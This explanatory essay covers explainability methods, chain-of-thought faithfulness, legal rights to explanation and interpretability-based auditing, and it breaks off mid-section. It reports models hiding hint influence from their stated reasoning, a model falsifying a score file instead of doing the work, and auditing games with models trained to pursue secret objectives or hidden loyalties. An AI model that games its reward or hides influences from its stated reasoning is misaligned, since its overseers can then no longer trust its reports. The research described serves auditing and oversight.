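Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

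The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on two tables of personal records, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, the researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs, fewer than one word in ten had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

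Two explanations can disagree without either being false. The two loan tables above disagree about whether income helped, and both are correct. Some methods measure the effect of a tiny change to the input and others measure the distance from a baseline, and Krishna and colleagues found that methods of the same kind tended to agree. But users seldom choose a method by the question it answers. The researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses about how to settle the conflict, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know. They favoured SHAP most, choosing it in about two-thirds of the conflicts that involved it.

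*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, and treating explanations as one signal among several when checking a model. Agreement would remove the need to choose between explanations, but it wouldn't show that the shared explanation is true.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can fail to predict what happens if an input changes, although people often use them for this purpose.

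Nobody can tell from an input's credit whether raising that input would raise or lower the score. Suppose two models each have a single input, which is 0 at the baseline and 10 for the applicant, and both give a score of 0 at the baseline and 20 for the applicant. In model A, the score rises steadily by 2 points per unit. In model B, it climbs to 30 at an input of 5 and then falls by 2 points per unit. The input's credit is 20 in both, because the credit has to equal the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. But raising the input from 10 to 11 takes the score to 22 in model A and to 18 in model B.

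The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
- The method is *linear*. If the model just adds up a separate score for each input, each input gets the credit it would have got alone.
- The inputs can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes that the user asks about.
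- The family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the case and bend freely elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

Suppose an analyst uses the credits to judge whether a score will rise or fall with income. *Sensitivity* is the rate at which the analyst's rule detects falling models, and *specificity* is the rate at which it clears rising ones, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that:

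specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that detects every falling model at least 80% of the time must therefore give a false alarm at least 80% of the time on some rising model. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, which is as good a trade-off as the theorem allows.

A credit of zero can also be misleading, because the input may still affect the output. In the "exclusive or" network with both inputs on and a baseline of both off, each input adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second. These contributions average to zero for each input, yet switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

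### How defenders can answer

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that credits mislead on the networks people actually train, which may be much better behaved than model B. To test such networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of five tables of data and three sets of images. They used the credits to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

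These experiments make the worst-case defence hard to maintain for the tasks tested. The image results are less damaging than they look, because the researchers asked about single pixels, which people seldom care about. A method that assigns credit to whole regions might do better.

Another reply is that Shapley values were never meant to predict the effect of a change. They divide the difference between an output and a baseline among the inputs, and they do that correctly by definition. This seems right, but it removes much of the values' appeal. A refused applicant who hears that their income lowered their score by 25 points will naturally conclude that earning more would help.

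*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting inputs one at a time can fail even for very simple models if the inputs are correlated. It also proves a positive result for crediting groups of inputs. In the loan example, such an explanation could credit 20 of the points to income and debt together, instead of splitting them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, one might ask whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, assuming that the output can't change faster than the inputs do. This method tests many counterfactuals, and creators can use it without knowing anything about the network's internals.

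### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Many language models supply their own explanations in a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning written out before the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises early evidence that this reasoning is often not a record of how the model reached its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models picked answers because of superficial cues in the prompt and then gave other reasons for them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes. Models could still reach the right answer, so in those cases the answer can't have depended entirely on the written steps.

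In 2025 researchers at Anthropic measured how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If a model answered B without the hint and C with it, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that training had rewarded for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so more detail did not indicate a more honest explanation.

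Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. A Claude model judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

Young also used another procedure, which counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained telltale words such as "professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges. The choice of procedure made a large difference for some hints:

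| Hint | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

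Nearly every model that followed the professor's opinion mentioned the professor, but in many cases, according to the Claude judge, the reasoning did not present that opinion as a reason for the answer. A person might likewise write "my boss prefers this one, but let me consider the merits" and then find merits in whatever the boss prefers.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young thinks this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous, and the model may have changed in between. The scores also contain some noise in both directions. For example, a model may switch to the hinted answer by coincidence, in which case there is no influence to report. So none of these percentages measures how honest a model is in general, though every model in the test left out some influences.

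People who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough count of keywords, the models referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suspects that models suppress the admission, but they may just be giving short answers to multiple-choice questions.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model gives an argument that A is larger than B and, in a separate conversation, an equally confident argument that B is larger than A, at least one is probably a rationalisation of an answer the model would have given anyway. Models trained to reason at length still produced such contradictions, but less often.

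All these tests compare one piece of text with another. As Parcalabescu and Frank have objected, they measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not what happens inside it. A chain of thought can still be useful without being complete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it may help people catch misbehaviour as long as signs of trouble often appear in it.

### How a model says it adds

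In one case, researchers were able to compare a model's explanation with evidence from inside the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed no carrying, but its written explanation described the school method, beginning "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1". The blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) reports that Hossenfelder, a physicist, concluded that the model lacks self-awareness.

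The reply correctly explains how to add, so a reader could mistake it for an account of what the model did. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* attributes the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain arithmetic from people's descriptions of the school method, but it developed its own way of doing arithmetic because that way reduced its error. Training did not require the two to match. ByteByteGo concludes that the model has no access to its own algorithms. That may be true of addition, but one false explanation doesn't establish whether models can ever report their internal processes.

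### When a report depends on what it describes

A model can describe itself accurately without examining itself. It may correctly say it is a transformer, for example, only because its training data included that fact. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, therefore counts a report as introspective only if the report would change if the internal state changed, and the model did not simply infer that state from its own earlier words.

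To test this, the researchers put a known concept into the model. For example, they recorded Claude's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on similar text in ordinary type. They then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

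Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, managed this about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The researchers saw no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. At those rates, a model that reports an injected thought is very likely right, but a "no" is weak evidence that nothing was injected. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, the model would answer "no" 180 times and be wrong 80 times. Even a correct report could contain invented details, such as how intense the thought felt, and the researchers call the ability "highly unreliable".

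Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a possible reason why some reports are faithful and others aren't. The researchers looked for activation patterns that make Claude more likely to use a particular word later. When they asked Claude to silently think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" appeared, and Claude then named soccer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Claude's report therefore depended on the pattern, as a faithful report should.

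But these patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity and cover only a few dozen concepts at a time. In another experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for an author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The part of the network that wrote the text evidently used information that Claude's report didn't reflect. If addition works similarly, that would explain why Haiku described the school method.

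Anthropic selected the patterns for their influence on what Claude might say, so it isn't very surprising that Claude can report them. The finding that so much lies outside them is more useful. The patterns can also reveal things that Claude doesn't mention unprompted. During tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a score file instead of improving the system it was working on, and the pattern for "manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false numbers. Anthropic describes the method as imperfect. Because it looks for single words, it could easily miss a plan that no single word describes.

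Creators may come to depend more on such tools. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that some models released in 2026 write out less of their reasoning than earlier ones did. Written reasoning is often incomplete, but anyone can read it, whereas checking activations requires access to the model's weights and a method for interpreting the activations.

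## What other people are owed and what they can take in

Most people affected by a model never see its weights or activations, so they depend on what its creators or the organisation using it tell them. A bank that fully understood its model would still have to decide what to tell an applicant it had refused.

### Who is asking, and for what

A person refused a loan wants to know why, whether the bank made a mistake, and what she could change. The loan officer wants to know whether to rely on the model's score. A regulator wants to know whether the bank treats people lawfully, which requires evidence about thousands of applicants. Outside researchers want to check the claims of the company that made the model, so they need enough access to repeat its tests.

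An answer about a model that is useful to one person may be useless to another. If the model is wrong about 5% of applicants, a regulator learns something important from that figure, but an applicant can't tell from it whether she is in the 5%.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it or put it into products, and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups wanted similar things from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of the users said current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The researchers suggest that builders' needs are better met because builders have more say in which transparency tools get made.

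The survey measures satisfaction, not understanding. Most of the policymakers were acquaintances of the researchers or people those acquaintances suggested. With only 56 policymakers, the 49% figure could be off by 13 points even if the researchers had picked them at random.

The researchers also asked about 13 features, such as source citations and independent audits. They compared how important people thought each feature was with how many said their AI tool had it, and found much larger gaps for users than for builders. The true gaps may be larger, because the researchers left out people who weren't sure whether their tool had a feature. If 30 of 100 users say a tool lets them appeal against its outputs, 20 say it doesn't, and 50 don't know, the feature counts as 60% available, although only 30 of the 100 know about it.

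### A phone contract for €10 a month

The European Union's main law on explanations is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

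Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, a part of the text that explains the law but isn't binding. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether the right existed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent also suggested that her credit standing was very good.

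The judges held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to the woman in this case, it had to explain how it reached the real one.

The explanation must also be short and clear enough for the person to use. The judges said a company can't meet this requirement by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation. Creel objected on similar grounds to the idea that tracing every step makes a computation transparent. The judges added that a complex calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining its decision.

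But they accepted a fairly modest kind of explanation. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, by running the model again. The ruling is therefore strict about the explanation principle but requires little under the knowledge principle, since a company may be able to comply without knowing how its network works inside.

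### When the company pleads a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to tell the woman anything more because its method was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect.

The Court of Justice decided that the company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The judges ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

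Disclosing the information to an authority deals with secrecy, but it doesn't help if the authority can't understand what it receives. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed what the woman should get: her data, the formula, the value the agency assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The list suits a points system, where an age between 30 and 39 might earn 12 points, but a neural network has no table of points for each factor.

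The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check its account. This check would work for any model because it requires only inputs and outputs. But the list would contain other people's data, so under the ruling it too would go to the authority or court first.

The ruling may also conflict with a method that Zhong, Chen and Rudin proposed to protect readable models from copying. A lender using the method adds true but irrelevant details, such as the applicant's age, to the reasons it gives. The researchers count such explanations as faithful, but a court that wants people to understand how a company actually used their data might disagree.

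### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when a machine decides alone. If a loan officer considers the score and then makes up her own mind, they may not apply. (The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily.)

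The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if an employee had the final word. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, doesn't already give the same right.

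*Article 13* concerns deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a high-risk system. The system's maker must design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups of people. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A maker whose system can't provide such information might argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output.

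In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. These are the current dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, unchanged |
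| Article 13, for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The right to an explanation took effect in August 2026, according to the page for *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and *Article 113*, on the same site, shows that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk systems to explain.

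The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption is from the whole Act, so it seems to cover Article 86 as well as Article 13. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never have to comply with either article. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

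The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, worries that the right could become a formality. Its paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should tell people enough to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to promptly say why if they think they owe no explanation. It proposes that official guidelines include these points, which the Act doesn't spell out.

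Collective actions may give some help to people who never complain. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, says that consumer organisations have been able to bring these actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026. An organisation could compare hundreds of explanations and notice a pattern that no single applicant would see.

### What an American lender must say

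American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either give a refused applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The rule applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

The lender has to state the principal reasons, and it can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. An acceptable reason would be that the applicant's card balances are too high compared with their credit limits. Official guidance suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

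The guidance also suggests that a lender using a scoring system can find the reasons for its decision by looking for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. This works well when each factor has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so the lender needs some method of dividing the score among the factors.

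### One refused loan under each rule

Consider again the applicant who scored 60 when the pass mark was 65, from a model that uses only income and debt. Suppose that the model is a neural network nobody can read, and that no employee reviewed the refusal. The bank runs the model again with higher incomes and finds that another €3,000 a year would have taken her to 65. A European bank would face the first four rules in this table and an American lender the last:

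| Rule | An answer that might be enough | What the bank needs to give it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | "We used your income and debt. With €3,000 more income, you would have passed." | The inputs and some extra runs of the model |
| GDPR, Article 22 | An employee hears her objections and reconsiders the refusal | Her records and someone with the authority to overrule the score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "The score decided the outcome, and your income was the main reason it was too low." | Knowledge of its own procedure and a way to compare the inputs |
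| AI Act, Article 13 | The model's maker tells the bank how accurate it is and where it is unreliable | The maker's test results |
| Regulation B | "Your income is insufficient for the amount of credit you requested." | A comparison with other applicants |

The bank can give all these answers without knowing the network's mechanism, but its answer under Regulation B depends on which applicants it compares her with. In the earlier Shapley value calculation, her income and debt both raised her score compared with a typical applicant, but her income lowered it compared with a typical successful applicant. Only the second comparison produces a reason to refuse her, and a lender would presumably use that one.

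The employee who reconsiders the refusal has the hardest job. He can check whether the bank recorded her income correctly and whether she has savings that the model doesn't consider, but he can't tell whether the model handles people like her badly unless someone has tested it on similar applicants. If he usually defers to the score, her right to a human review won't help her much.

The advice about income may also go out of date, because the bank might retrain the model before she applies again. None of the answers explains why income affects the model's decisions so much. She may not need to know this to challenge the refusal, but the bank would need to know more to be sure that the model handles unusual applicants sensibly.

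### Clear models and missed mistakes

The loan officer has to decide whether to trust a particular score. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that seeing how a model works can hinder that decision. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula, including the number it multiplied each fact by, and the other half saw only its inputs and prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about the same apartments, and the models gave the same predictions after rounding. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from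 how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and another 250 who had no model. After some practice, each person judged 12 apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. This can happen if, for example, a formula adds $300,000 for each bathroom. It would value a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $600,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom, though few buyers would pay that much for two extra bathrooms.

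People who saw the formula with two facts were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than they were, so following it more closely would have helped them, but they didn't follow it significantly more closely than others did. On the two odd apartments, people who had seen a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who hadn't.

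The researchers suspected that the formula took up people's attention, so they failed to notice the strange number of bathrooms. The later experiments support this:

- In the second, they lowered the prices to match typical American homes and got much the same results.
- In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and then had a chance to revise it. Those who saw a formula were now better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments.
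- In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Among them, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If someone first guesses $1 million, the model predicts $1.4 million and the person settles on $1.1 million, they have moved a quarter of the way. People moved about as far towards a clear model that used two facts as towards an opaque one that used eight.

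When the researchers went back over the first two experiments, they found that people who saw the formula with eight facts did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but it fits the idea that too much information gets in the way.

These results count against the idea that a bank can make its loan officers better at spotting errors just by showing them the model's formula. A warning that an applicant is unusual might help more, and the bank could produce one without understanding the model, by comparing the applicant with the people in the training data. But the results don't refute Rudin's case for readable models. The participants were members of the public who earned $2.50 for judging apartments one after another. An auditor with a day to study the two-fact formula would probably notice that it ignores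 bedrooms, and could warn everyone who uses it.

### Explanations that make people trust wrong answers

Training in data science doesn't prevent people from misunderstanding explanations of a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools, including SHAP, to look for common faults in a model and its data. They then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Smith and colleagues cite this as evidence that such charts can give even technical users a false sense of security.

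*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an experiment with 199 participants that tested ways to make people think harder about an AI system's advice. The designs included asking people to decide before they saw the advice, and making them wait for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they received the advice with an explanation. This agrees with the third apartment experiment, where people also made their own estimates first. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

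Language models add a further difficulty because they can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In their experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model's responses. Participants relied more on responses that came with an explanation, whether those responses were right or wrong.

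People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources help because people can check them without knowing anything about the model, and contradictions warn them that something is wrong. If a model learns to write more consistent explanations without becoming more accurate, its errors could be harder to catch.

The explanations in this experiment gave supporting details for an answer, such as facts about the subject, rather than describing how the model reached it. But chatbot users may not notice the difference. Someone who asks "why?" usually gets an argument that the answer is correct, which is what they need if the argument is sound. If it isn't, the explanation can leave them worse off than the answer alone.

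### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

All these recipients had to judge a model's outputs. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues asked whether people can learn from a model something that no person knew before. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person.

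The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations. In a given position, the program considers several lines of play and prefers one. The researchers compared its activations along the preferred line with those along a worse one, and searched for a direction that gave the preferred line the higher reading in many positions. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) for the preferred line and (1, 2) for the worse one, the direction (1, 0) gives readings of 3 and 1. The researchers favoured directions that used few of the activations because they expected simpler concepts to be easier to learn.

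Many such directions would be useless to people, so the researchers applied two tests. To see whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To see whether the concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from games between strong human players.

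The researchers then worked with four leading grandmasters. Each player first tried to solve positions that illustrated several concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have made in them, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the final round than in the first.

The grandmasters learned the concepts from well-chosen examples, without a formula or a verbal definition. The researchers used the network's internals to choose the examples, but neither they nor the players had to work out how the network calculated its moves. It seems people can take in some of what a network has learned while its mechanism remains largely unknown.

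Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and the researchers compared each player only with their own earlier score, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with unfamiliar positions. The players were also among the best in the world and already knew how to study a chess position. The result gives some support to physicists who hope that people will be able to learn from solutions that machines find. It is weaker evidence that a bank could teach its customers what a credit model has learned, since few of them would want to study dozens of other people's loan applications.

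## What tests would show that creators understand a system

Creators who say they understand a model can test that claim by predicting what it will do with new inputs, changing one behaviour without disturbing others, finding a fault that someone has hidden in it, or using their explanation to prove how well it performs. Similarly, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero showed what they had learned by choosing better moves in new positions.

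### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

Anyone with access to a model can run it on a new prompt and see what it does. To show that they understand the model, its creators have to predict the result beforehand, and do so better than someone who has only read the prompt.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and find its cause by editing the prompts. In one case, a user asked Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the result can be 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. It had apparently relied on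 the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the answers, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder with labelled features and two AI models trained to describe activations in words or answer questions about them.

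None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools sometimes supplied a useful clue, but sometimes they missed the relevant information or were misleading. They also rarely linked causes to effects. For the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of one tool's descriptions contained an explicit causal statement.

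Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because that would have been too close to running the experiment. This rule also excluded activation patching, which provides much of the best evidence about circuits. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations to predict behaviour, but not against every way of studying mechanisms. OpenAI's researchers did predict a new mistake from the bracket-counting circuit in their sparse model, though that model was tiny.

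### Changing one behaviour and nothing else

Suppose the creators of the small counting network want it to output 1 whenever at least one input is on. Halving the multiplier of −2 does this and changes nothing else.

If the creators had the difference network but believed it was the counting network, the same edit would not have the effect they predicted. Halving the multiplier on its second hidden neuron would make it output 0.5 instead of 1 when only y is on, and it would still output 0 when both inputs are on. The creators would learn that their explanation was false, even though it had correctly predicted all four outputs before the edit.

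A common way to change a large model's behaviour is *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it is being evaluated. In that work, simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

Researchers can make a useful edit to a model without understanding it well. For example, they can calculate a steering direction without knowing how the model uses it. Editing is a more demanding test of understanding if the creators must also predict what else the edit will change. Checking those predictions would require measuring a wide range of other behaviours before and after the edit.

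### Finding a fault that somebody planted

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a fault and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to give whatever answers the scoring programs used in training mistakenly favoured, and to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not.

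People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare tools reliably. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes then giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often failing because it held on to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

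In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed the guess. Anthropic found that these tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the game. But the company scored the agent on the same game it had used to develop it, so the agent may do worse elsewhere.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour they made four versions. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it, and in each pair one version had stronger training in secrecy than the other. An AI agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses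 was right:

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but without the helper model they did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that use activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. On harder targets, these tools often made the agent less successful. The honesty direction was one of the worst, so a steering direction's name may not describe its effect.

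Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help the investigating agents. Some agents barely used the tool, some couldn't separate its useful output from noise, and others had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

Even the best rate, 58%, is far from Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most problems, and the scoring was lenient. A company with ten suspicions about a model would still have to work out which one was right. Researchers had also added these faults through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than faults that develop by themselves. The tools that failed to help Karvonen and colleagues had all done well in earlier games with planted faults.

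### Harmful requests and a simpler tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether these were useful for the practical task of detecting when a user was asking a model for help with something harmful. They compared features from autoencoders with a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations.

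They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds. Some of the test prompts hid a harmful request behind an unfamiliar trick. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

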